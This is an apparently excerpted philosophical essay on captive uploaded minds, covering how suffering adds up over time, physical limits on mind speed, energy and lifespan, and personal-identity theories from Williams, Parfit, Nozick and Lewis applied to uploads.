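His nearly memoryless mind also creates a problem for Zuboff. Suppose a controller resets that mind after one second of constant pain and runs it for another second. Its state never changes, so the reset has no effect and the mind is in pain for two seconds. Zuboff would have to say either that two seconds of this pain is no worse than one, or that a reset with no effect halves the suffering. Both are hard to believe, so it seems safer to count every run.

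Resets can still affect how bad each day is. A mind that forgets cannot build up despair over years of captivity, but it also cannot get used to its conditions.

Resets can also make the option to leave useless. In the earlier example, a woman learned after one year that her life would be bad, and could then leave. A controller who restored her to her starting state every eleven months could hold her indefinitely without refusing a request to leave, because she would never learn enough to make one. A limit on total running time could protect her, but only if it counted time across all runs and the controller could not alter it.

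### Long mild captivity and short severe captivity

The formula also counts a long, mild captivity as worse than a short, severe one whenever the long one is long enough. Multiplying duration by intensity gives 10,000 for 10,000 subjective years at an intensity of 1, but only 1,000 for 10 years at an intensity of 100. The formula therefore makes the mild captivity ten times worse, though many people would choose it over the severe one.

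One way to make sense of that choice is to say that badness rises faster than intensity, a view Mogensen attributes to the philosophers Jamie Mayerfeld and Thomas Hurka. If badness is again the square of intensity, the mild captivity still scores 10,000 but the severe one scores 100,000. Even so, a mild captivity of more than 100,000 years would be worse than the severe one. On a *threshold view*, by contrast, some pain is so severe that no amount of mild pain can outweigh it.

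| How badness adds up | Which is worse? | Can more years of mild captivity change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity × time | Mild captivity | It is already worse |
| Intensity squared × time | Severe captivity | Yes, after 100,000 years |
| Threshold between 1 and 100 | Severe captivity | No |

In the 1990s, the American philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin pointed out a problem for the view that mild pain can never outweigh extreme pain. Compared with 10 years of pain at an intensity of 100, a pain that is 10 per cent less intense but lasts twice as long seems worse. Reducing the intensity by another 10 per cent and doubling the duration again seems to make it worse still. After 44 such steps, the intensity is about 1 and the pain lasts about 176 trillion years. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then the final mild pain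 is worse than the 10 years of extreme pain.

People who simply add up suffering accept this conclusion, and they can point out that nobody has a reliable intuition about 176 trillion years of anything. Rachels instead denied that A must be worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, and Temkin argued that we should take this possibility seriously. But if rankings can be circular, no single number can express how bad each future is, so neither the simple formula nor an expected value can rank them all.

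Defenders of a threshold deny that every step in the sequence makes things worse. They say that at some point a pain is so bad that no length of the next, slightly milder one could be worse. It is hard to believe that a 10 per cent drop in intensity could matter so much, but they can reply that unbearable pain differs in kind from bearable pain, even if the boundary between them is blurred. Risk is a harder problem for them, because if the threshold is absolute, any chance of a moment above it, however small, outweighs the certainty of a million years just below it.

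A compromise is to count each additional year of mild pain for less, so that the total approaches a limit. This avoids a sharp boundary between kinds of pain. But applying the same discount to severe pain would mean that the ten-thousandth year of torment hardly mattered, even though the mind might feel it as intensely as the first.

Someone who adds up suffering should worry about any captivity without exit, even if it is only uncomfortable, because given enough time it becomes worse than any brief torture. For someone who holds a threshold view, losing the power to die matters most when the suffering is already severe. But captivity that is tolerable at first might become unbearable after a thousand years of the same routine.

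## Physical limits on how fast, how many and how long

A million copies running at 1,000 times human speed was an arbitrary example, but physics does limit such numbers. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and the usable energy within reach is probably finite. These limits are so high that a controller would usually run into engineering or financial problems long before reaching them.

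### How fast a mind could run

Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 10 to 100 metres per second, and light travels at 300 million metres per second. In a machine with the size and layout of a brain, signals could therefore travel at most 3 million times faster than in the fastest of these fibres and 30 million times faster than in the slowest. A mind that speeds up evenly must speed up all its signals by the same factor, so it could run at most roughly 3 million times faster.

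Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for uploading, express the limit on an upload's speed as a maximum distance between its computers. The fastest signals take about a millisecond to cross the brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so an upload running at human speed could use computers 300 kilometres apart. At 1,000 times human speed the distance shrinks to 300 metres, and at a million times to 30 centimetres. At 3 million times it is 10 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain, though a smaller machine could run faster still.

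The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar estimate in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of uploads. He takes nerve signals to travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and electronic signals at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. He also estimates how quickly a computer could work out what each neuron does next. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If simulating one firing takes 10,000 switching cycles, the upload runs about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks at least that speed-up is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

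Suppose a mind needs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second to run at human speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about that many while drawing 700 watts. Equally efficient hardware running the mind a million times faster would draw 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces, in a space about 30 centimetres across. No known cooling system could remove that heat. Cutting the power to one kilowatt would require chips 700,000 times more efficient.

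The size of the hardware also limits its speed. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates that dedicated circuits might run a brain-like AI one or two million times faster than a brain. But a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100 chip if each connection had its own circuit. Laid flat, that silicon would cover a square 16 metres wide, and light would need about 50 nanoseconds to cross it. A brain running a million times faster could tolerate a delay of only one nanosecond, so engineers would have to stack the circuits very densely, which makes cooling harder.

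A thousandfold speed-up is much less exotic. It would take about 700 kilowatts, and the machines could fill a large hall. Even so, messages between servers in today's data centres often take around a microsecond, which is all the delay such a mind could tolerate.

Early uploads might be no faster than people. Most of the large neural simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ran hundreds or thousands of times slower than biology, and one from 2005, with as many neurons as a human brain, needed 50 days to simulate one second. Sandberg and Bostrom attributed the slowness mainly to researchers building models as large as their computers could handle, and expected even early uploads to run close to human speed.

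Speed also cuts a captive mind off from anyone who might help. A mind running at a million times human speed waits almost two subjective years if an operator takes one minute to answer its request to leave, and about 2,700 years if the answer takes a day.

### How much energy a mind needs

Rolf Landauer first formulated the principle that sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information in 1961, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). The minimum for each erased bit, as the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to:

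1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A mind that erases 10¹⁵ bits a second would need at least 3 microwatts. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 7 million times as much.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A controller that surrounded it with solar collectors and computers working at Landauer's limit could run about 10³² such minds at once. Colder computers would need less energy per erased bit but would shed heat more slowly. A shell at 30 kelvin could run only ten times as many minds as one at 300 kelvin, and it would have to be 100 times wider to shed the same heat.

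*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives a much lower figure of 10²⁵ minds per star, using an estimate of 10⁴² operations a second per star and 10¹⁷ per brain. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* repeats the result as a minimum, and calls the usual method of estimating the brain's computing needs "handwavy". The 10³² figure is ten million times higher because Landauer's limit allows about 100,000 times more operations than Bostrom assumed, and because it assumes a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100 times fewer than in his estimate.

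Nobody knows how many operations a second are needed to match a human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. One of his methods uses the brain's energy consumption to set a limit. If a brain uses 20 watts and needs at least Landauer's minimum energy to erase each bit, it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

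Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain. An upload also has to reproduce a particular person, which may take far more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simplified spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the electrical activity within each neuron, and 10⁴³ for a model that follows individual molecules.

| Operations per second | Power per mind at Landauer's limit | Minds per star at that limit | Power per mind on H100 chips | Minds per star on H100 chips |
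|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 30 nanowatts | 10³⁴ | 7 watts | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ (his middle estimate) | 3 microwatts | 10³² | 700 watts | 5 × 10²³ |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his range) | 0.3 milliwatts | 10³⁰ | 70 kilowatts | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10¹⁸ (simplified neurons) | 3 milliwatts | 10²⁹ | 700 kilowatts | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² (detailed neurons) | 30 watts | 10²⁵ | 7 gigawatts | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

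The columns for Landauer's limit assume that each operation erases one bit. An arithmetic operation on today's chips erases many more, so real machines would support fewer minds even if they erased each bit with the least possible energy. The H100 columns leave out cooling, memory and communication between chips, and newer chips do more work per watt. Efficiency has already improved a great deal. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a post on Sandberg's blog, puts graphics chips at about one billionth of a joule per operation, more than 1,000 times what the H100 uses for low-precision arithmetic.

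Using H100 chips, a controller could run 1.4 million minds on one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, if each mind needed 10¹⁵ operations a second. If an upload needs 10²² operations a second, the same gigawatt could not run even one at human speed.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle avoid most erasure by keeping a record of its steps and then undoing them. Such *reversible* computing could use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, but a machine would still have to erase the errors it corrected, and nobody has built a large computer this way.

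Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) derives a speed limit that applies even to reversible computing. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can pass from one distinct state to another. A kilogram of matter with all its mass available as energy could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Packed into a litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits, but it would be at around a billion degrees, so nobody could build such a machine. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed upload needs 10,000 terabytes, so the kilogram could store about 10¹⁴ different uploads, although it could perform enough operations to run vastly more.

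Bostrom's largest estimate, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces, is at least 10⁵⁸ human lives. He multiplies the capacity of one star by the number of stars a civilisation could reach, assuming that no other civilisation has claimed them first.

### Whether a mind could run for ever

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* that a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thought. He assumed that as a creature gets colder, its speed of thought and the energy it uses per thought both fall in proportion to its temperature.

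Suppose the creature cools in stages. In each stage it halves its temperature and doubles how long the stage lasts. It thinks half as fast for twice as long, so every stage contains the same amount of thought, but each thought costs half as much. If the first stage takes one unit of energy, all the stages together take:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The creature would have infinitely many thoughts for two units of energy.

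This simple version fails because, below a certain temperature, the creature makes heat faster than it can radiate it away. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature is awake for a shrinking share of the time and cools while it sleeps. If it halves its waking share each time it halves its temperature, each stage has to last four times as long as the one before to hold the same amount of thought. The total energy is still two units, and the creature doesn't notice the gaps. By Dyson's calculation, a society as complex as humanity could think forever on the energy the Sun gives off in several hours.

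Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered, in 1998, that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The usual explanation is a constant energy in empty space, called *dark energy*. In *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman applied this to Dyson's argument. Accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. It also keeps space from ever cooling below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Starting from today's background temperature of just under 3 kelvin, Dyson's creature could halve its temperature only about 100 times. After that, each new thought would use as much energy as the last, and the creature's finite supply would run out.

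Krauss and Starkman thought endless life would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating, partly because whatever wakes a hibernating mind must use energy and eventually break. Dyson later accepted their conclusion for digital life but not for analogue life. A digital memory keeps its states apart with a fixed energy gap, so it stops working once the energy available for each step falls far enough. Dyson's exception would therefore not apply to an upload on a digital computer.

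This argument assumes that dark energy stays constant, which recent observations have put in doubt. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported that its data fitted better if dark energy had weakened over time. When the team combined the map with other measurements, the evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova survey it used. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. Later that year the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its supernovae, and the highest figure dropped to 3.2. If dark energy faded to nothing, the permanent warmth and the limit on reachable energy could disappear. If its effect eventually reversed, the universe might collapse and destroy every mind in it.

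The energy supply would last a very long time even if Krauss and Starkman are right. *A Dying Universe* (1997), by Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin, divides the future into eras according to what would still be giving off energy.

| Era | When it ends, in years | Main source of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | About 10¹⁴ | Starlight |
| Stellar remnants | About 10³⁹ | Dead stars, rare collisions and decaying protons |
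| Black holes | About 10¹⁰⁰ | Radiation from evaporating black holes |
| Darkness | No clear end | Almost nothing |

The end of the second era depends on whether protons decay. Adams and Laughlin assumed that protons last about 10³⁷ years, but experiments have shown only that they last longer than about 10³⁴ years. Computers made of ordinary matter could not survive proton decay, so a controller that wanted to last into the era of black holes would have to build itself out of something else.

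### Whether waiting would buy more time

If erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, a controller might save its energy and run its captives later. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković made this argument about aliens in 2017, suggesting that alien civilisations might be dormant until the universe is cold enough for the same energy to support 10³⁰ times as much computation.

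Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. A computer has to get rid of the disorder it creates, and Sandberg and his co-authors had assumed that it must dump it into the cold background of space. But the universe today contains plenty of matter that is still far from maximum disorder and could absorb it instead. Erasing one bit this way uses up one bit of that matter's order, and this rate doesn't improve as the universe cools. Their reply seems right, so a controller has no thermodynamic reason to delay, and estimates of future computation shouldn't include an extra factor of 10³⁰ for waiting.

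Keeping minds slowed or paused also uses resources. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an upload's speed roughly halves its computing costs, but the upload still needs about as much memory. Once memory becomes the main expense, slowing the mind further saves very little. A controller that paused its captives for a trillion years would have to maintain their stored states throughout.

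### Why an endless run would repeat

A computer with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, each state determines the next, so once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence in a loop. This must happen within 2ᴺ steps. If the upload lives in a simulated world, N must include the memory that stores that world.

A human mind has an enormous number of possible states. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the settings of individual neurons take about 10¹⁴ bits to describe, which is negligible compared with the bits needed to describe the wiring between them. Even 10¹⁴ bits allow a number of states that has 30 trillion digits. A system that moved among those states at random would typically start to repeat after a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of that number,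 and the square root has 15 trillion digits.

Krauss and Starkman later put the total number of possible operations in an accelerating universe at about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰. A commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* cites this as the upper bound for physics that isn't "weird". Energy would therefore run out long before a mind had exhausted its possible states. A mind must repeat states only if it has endless time and energy but finite memory. It could avoid repetition by adding memory very slowly, since 400 extra bits would be enough to number each of those 10¹²⁰ operations uniquely.

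A mind could still start looping much sooner, either because a controller resets it or because it settles into a short cycle in an unchanging environment. Bostrom and Zuboff disagreed about whether the repeated days would add suffering.

### How long a controller could last

Most human institutions fail long before they reach any physical limit, because rulers die, successors change the rules, and records decay. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would remove these sources of change. An institution run by AGI could store a detailed description of its goals and pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

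The first part of the argument concerns storage. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year, and that the controller's goals take up 10¹⁵ bits. With one copy, about 10²¹ errors would occur over a trillion years. If the controller keeps 11 copies and repairs them every year by majority vote, it loses a bit only when at least six copies of that bit flip in the same year. The chance of this is about 5 × 10⁻³⁴ per bit per year, so the chance of even one lasting error in a trillion years is about one in two million.

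This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A war, a software fault or a disaster could damage many of them at once, so Finnveden and his co-authors want the copies spread over a wide area. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt such an institution.

Hanson expects uploads to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. A controller who saved captive minds that often would lose at most five minutes of a mind's life to a hardware failure or to the mind's own attempt to end its existence.

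Preserving a goal is harder than preserving a file, because the goals of current AI systems aren't stored separately where an engineer could lock them. Even an unchanged description of a goal might lead to different behaviour in new circumstances, much as judges disagree over how an old constitution applies to new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest keeping copies of the minds that understood the goal at the start, so that later systems could restart and consult them. This might work, but nobody has tested it over even a decade, and the earlier minds might have no clear answer about situations they had never imagined.

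The argument is strongest for a controller without rivals. A controller with rivals might have to bargain with them, change its goals, or give up its captives to free hardware for defence. A stable goal prolongs captivity only if it gives the controller a motive to keep its captives running.

### The difference between finite and short

The speed of light firmly limits how fast signals can travel within a mind, although a smaller machine can run faster before reaching that limit. Landauer's limit sets an equally firm minimum on the energy needed to erase each bit, but reversible computing might leave fewer bits to erase. Lloyd's limit holds for any computer that obeys quantum mechanics, and no practical design comes near it. The case against endless digital life is strong but less certain, because part of it depends on how dark energy behaves.

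Even if that case is correct, it offers a captive little protection. At Krauss and Starkman's limit, a single mind using 10¹⁵ operations a second could live for about 4 × 10⁹⁷ subjective years. Captivity for a trillionth of a trillionth of that time would still last more than 10⁷³ subjective years.

Even a short-lived controller could hold a mind captive for a long subjective time, since a mind running at a million times human speed would live a thousand subjective years in less than nine hours.

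The cost of running a mind is a more practical obstacle. If an upload needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a subjective year on H100 chips takes about $600 of electricity, not counting the hardware. A thousand years would take about $600,000, which many private individuals could afford. If the upload needs 10²² operations a second, each subjective year takes about $6 billion, and at present efficiency only states and the largest companies could hold anyone for long. In the coming decades, who could run an upload therefore depends far more on how much detail it requires than on the eventual fate of the universe.

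## Whether the suffering of a future copy would be yours

Suppose a woman learns that a controller may one day torment an upload of her brain. She might pity the upload, or she might be afraid for herself, as she would be before a painful operation. Pity makes sense whoever the sufferer is, but fear for herself makes sense only if the upload would be her, or would be related to her in whatever way gives people a special concern for their own futures. Philosophers discuss that relation as part of *personal identity*, the question of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

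### Two descriptions of one experiment

Bernard Williams found that whether future suffering would be yours seemed to depend on how someone told the story. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), he imagines a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B, so that A's body ends up with B's memories and character, and B's body with A's. Before the swap, an experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get which treatment.

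Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, and the experimenter tortures B's body instead. The person in B's body remembers making the choice and complains that he made it to avoid being tortured. A and B seem to have exchanged bodies, and A seems to have been wise to try to protect the body that would end up with his memories.

Williams then tells a different story, in which someone who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first make you forget this warning, then make you forget everything else, and then give you false memories copied from another living person's brain. None of this is any comfort. People can wake from an accident in great pain and with no memory, and the prospect of going mad first only makes the torture more frightening. But the same thing happened to A in the machine, so it now seems that A should fear for the body he already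 has.

To look for a point at which the fear should stop, Williams lists six procedures. In each case, the experimenter tortures A's body afterwards.

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes.
3. A's character changes and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. The experimenter copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
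6. The experimenter also puts A's character and memories into B's body.

A clearly has reason to fear the torture in procedure 1, and it is hard to see why any later change would remove that reason. Procedures 5 and 6 do exactly the same things to A's body and differ only in what happens to B. The person left in A's body is therefore exactly the same in both, so if he isn't A in procedure 6 because A has moved to B's body, he isn't A in procedure 5 either. A would then have ceased to exist somewhere earlier in the list, but no step looks like the point where that happens.

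Williams tentatively concluded that A should choose to have the experimenter torture B's body, though he called this risky. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, observes that much of the later debate concerns a contrast Williams noticed. People identify a person with memories when they imagine the experiment from outside, but with a body when they imagine it from A's point of view. A brain scan invites the same two reactions. From outside, the woman seems to go into the computer with her memories. But if someone tells her "I will scan you, and then I will hurt the upload", she may reasonably wonder why that should hurt *her*.

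### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that whether a future copy would be you was the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a teletransporter that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the recording to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. In a second version, the scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who will carry on with his life. Most people who would call the first version a way to travel find it much harder to say the same of the second, in which both men exist.

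In Parfit's case of division, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other, so he is apparently neither. But if only one transplant had succeeded, most people would say that he had survived, and the success of the other can hardly make the outcome as bad for him as death. Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters in survival.

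Parfit thinks psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and a person at another, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that someone later acts on. It is strong if there are at least half as many links as a normal person has from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so a man of 80 may be continuous with a boy of 8 whose life he has largely forgotten. Parfit thinks any cause of these links will do, including a scanner. If he is right, the woman has much the same reason to fear an upload's pain as she has to fear her own pain next year.

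### Four theories and four cases

*Animalism*, which Eric Olson defends in *The Human Animal* (1997), is the view that each of us is a living organism. Psychological continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an organism to survive. A patient in a permanent coma is still the same organism, and a computer program isn't an organism.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed the *closest-continuer* theory, under which a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and no one else does so at least as closely.

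David Lewis tried to keep both Parfit's view and the ordinary belief that identity matters. In his postscripts to *Survival and Identity* (1983), he treats a person as a series of short-lived stages linked by psychological continuity and connectedness. On this view, if a man divides, there were two people all along, who shared the same stages until the division. A teaching handout by deRosset (2023) compares them to two highways that share a stretch of road and then separate.

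The table shows whether, on each theory, you would have a self-interested reason to fear the suffering of each kind of human-derived mind. It assumes that for an animalist, this reason depends on identity. Olson himself allows that practical concern might depend on psychology instead, so an animalist could deny that the upload is you and still think you have reason to fear for it.

| Theory | Gradual upload | Scan that leaves the original alive | Revived preserved brain | Reconstruction from writings and recordings |
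|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological (Parfit) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough memory and character survive | Very little |
| Animalist (Olson) | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Yes | No | Yes, if the damage is slight | Probably not |
| Overlapping persons (Lewis) | Yes | Yes, before the scan | Yes, if enough memory and character survive | Probably not |

In a gradual upload, engineers replace a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts until the whole mind runs on a computer. On Parfit's and Lewis's views, the slow pace makes no difference, because a sudden scan would preserve the same psychological links. On Nozick's view, it helps that there is never another candidate for being the original person. An animalist will say that the organism can survive with some artificial parts, as people do with pacemakers, but that it doesn't become a computer. Many people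 find the gradual procedure less alarming than a sudden one because no single neuron seems to matter. This reasoning has the same form as Williams's list, so anyone who rejects that argument should be wary of this one.

If a woman's brain is scanned to make an upload and she survives, Nozick's theory implies that the upload isn't her, because the surviving woman is a closer continuer. But if her body had died during the scan, the upload would have been her. Her reason to fear the upload's captivity would therefore depend on whether her original body survived. If it died and there were two equally good uploads, neither would be her, so a controller could remove her reason for fear by making a second victim. Williams, writing before Nozick, thought a "best candidate" rule suits lawyers who must decide who owns a piece of property, but makes no sense as a guide to what someone should expect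 to feel. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, comes closer to Nozick. She accepts Parfit's arguments about identity but thinks that what matters requires a single continuing life, which division doesn't provide.

On Lewis's account, the answer differs before and after the scan. Before it, the woman in the chair is a stage of two people, one who will leave the clinic and one who will wake in the computer. They share every thought, so neither can wish for her own survival in particular. They can wish for at least one of them to survive, which Lewis calls the weak desire, or for both to survive, which he calls the strong desire. He illustrates this with insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company periodically records a customer's mind and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. Someone who would be content with this arrangement has mainly the weak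 desire.

Lewis was writing about survival, and fear of suffering seems to work differently. One good survivor might satisfy a woman's wish to live on, but would not reassure her if she knew that somebody now thinking her thoughts would spend centuries in torment. The number of copies could matter too. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, suggests that someone about to split should divide their expectations evenly between the resulting people. On that view, if a controller makes a million captive uploads from one scan of the woman, she should expect only about a one-in-a-million chance of being the person who walks away from the scan.

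After the scan, the woman outside the computer shares no stages with the upload. On Lewis's account, she should stop fearing for herself at that moment, although the danger has not changed. Parfit's view avoids this sudden change. He discusses sleeping pills that erase the memory of the last half-hour before sleep. Nobody who wakes tomorrow will remember what the person thinks during that half-hour, but it would be strange for her to stop caring about tomorrow. By analogy, a woman scanned an hour ago has nearly as much reason to fear for the upload as she had before the scan. The analogy weakens with time, since an upload from a scan made 30 years ago continues the life of a much younger woman.

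**A revived preserved brain.** If doctors repair the original brain and give it a new body, the patient is the same person on most theories, as long as enough of her memory and character survives. Williams imagined a similar case, in which doctors store the information from a man's brain in a device while they repair the brain, and he thought it would be an exaggeration to deny that the man still had his memories afterwards. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the brain a more central role and holds that self-interested concern requires physical continuity. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) challenges this view by re-examining Williams's argument. Animalists disagree about whether a brain on its own is a drastically reduced organism or just an organ, and about whether an organism that has entirely stopped living can resume the same life. If the company instead scans the preserved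 brain and runs the result on a computer, the case is an upload with no surviving original, and anyone who thinks survival requires the same brain will say that the patient has died.

**A reconstruction from writings and recordings.** The psychological theories also give little reason for fear here. Williams distinguishes remembering something from learning it again by how much new information a person needs. An upload that recalls a childhood holiday has had that information all along, whereas a model trained on the woman's diary has learned about the holiday much as her biographer might. Nobody wrote down most of what she remembers. How much a future AI could infer from such records is a technical question, but if it had to invent most of the mind, the result would be about as closely connected to her as a very good impersonator would be.

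The reconstruction might still sincerely claim her life as its own past. Theodore Sider's *Asymmetric personal identity* argues that identity can hold in only one direction. Its example is a character called Mitty, who is one person by day and another by night. Night-time Mitty can truly say that he was daytime Mitty, but daytime Mitty would be wrong to say "I will fight crime this evening". If Sider is right, a reconstruction could be correct that it *was* the woman, even though she was correct that she would never *be* it.

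### How much change removes the reason for fear

Parfit thinks a person may reasonably care less about a future self to whom she is more weakly connected. Williams thinks that losing memories makes no difference to the fear of pain. These views have very different implications for a long captivity, during which a mind could lose its memories and its other connections to its earlier self.

Suppose the woman discounts her concern in proportion to the surviving links, and half of those links disappear every 50 subjective years. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic holds for any steady rate. After *t* years her concern has fallen to 2^(−t/50) of its starting level. Adding this up over an endless captivity gives:

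50 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 72 years

She would therefore fear an endless captivity no more than 72 years of equally severe suffering that concerned her fully. Lewis's view has a similar effect. In his original paper he arbitrarily set 137 years as the limit on how long connections last, and inferred that a body that lived longer would come to house different people. With that limit, people connected to her would endure less than 0.02 per cent of a million-year captivity. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* rejects this conclusion, arguing that a future person can be you without any direct psychological connection and that Lewis's view leads to absurdities. Parfit's own view doesn't require the discount either, because an unbroken chain of continuity could link her to the last year as well as the first.

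A controller could also stop the links from fading by restoring the captive mind to its original state at the end of every year. Each new year would then begin with her memories intact, so her present self would stay closely connected to it. A thousand such years would count as about 993 years at full concern, assuming that repeated runs add suffering. The same resets would keep her from learning enough to ask to leave.

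A controller could also deliberately alter a mind before making it suffer. Williams allows that changing a person can remove some fears. Someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread being on a mountain if she knows that a doctor will cure her phobia first. Grief, shame and boredom also depend on character, so the controller could remove them by changing what the mind cares about. But physical pain hardly depends on character or belief, and Williams thinks that being altered before the torture is a second thing to dread.

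Parfit replies with a longer series of cases. In the first, surgeons leave a person alone. In later cases they replace more and more of his body and mind, until in the last they destroy him and build a replica of the film star Greta Garbo out of new matter. No single small step seems to decide whether he survives, yet he plainly doesn't survive as Garbo. So Williams can't infer from the smallness of each step that A's fear should extend to the end of the list. Williams can answer that his experimenter rewrites A's brain but never replaces it, but this is of little use for an upload. If a controller gradually overwrites every part of an upload's program with someone else's, nothing of the first mind remains except perhaps the machine it ran on. The captive would then have very little reason to fear what comes afterwards, though she might reasonably fear the overwriting itself, which would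 end her life and leave another victim in her place.

Parfit accepts that in the middle of his series there may be no fact about whether the survivor is the original person. Williams thinks someone facing such a case would have no coherent way to anticipate it. A woman who hears that the controller will hurt one of five people can hope that it won't be her, and she knows that the event will settle whether it is. If nothing could settle whether the sufferer is her, she can neither imagine the pain as her own nor dismiss it, and she can't half-expect it as though it were half hers. On Parfit's view, she can ask the more practical question of how many of her memories and traits will survive, and let her concern vary accordingly.

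### Lewis on survival in a branching universe

In a lecture shortly before his death in 2001, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, Lewis argued that on one interpretation of physics, nobody should expect to die. If he was right, escape through death would be impossible even without a controller preventing it.

In the *many-worlds* interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Physicists give each branch a weight, which Lewis called its intensity, equal to the probability of that outcome in ordinary physics. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a device that releases poison if a radioactive atom decays. If the atom has a one-half chance of decaying within an hour, the cat dies in branches with half the total intensity and lives in the rest. According to University of Manchester researchers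 who study Lewis's work, he thought the cat should ignore the branches in which it dies when working out what to expect, because there is no experience of being dead. On this view, the cat should be confident of surviving even ten such hours, although the surviving branches would then have only 1/1,024 of the original intensity.

Every cause of death is ultimately physical, so the argument would apply to old age as well as to poison, but it would not guarantee good health. Lewis drew a corollary he called terrifying, which *Should we fear quantum torment?* (Aranyosi, 2012) describes as the prospect of living forever in an increasingly damaged state. Lewis didn't regard this as evidence against many worlds, though he had other objections to the theory. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) extends the worry beyond quantum mechanics. If the universe is large enough to contain endless near-copies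 of everyone, and being a copy is enough to be the same person, some continuation of every person always exists. Turchin classes this as a suffering risk and stresses that the idea is one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

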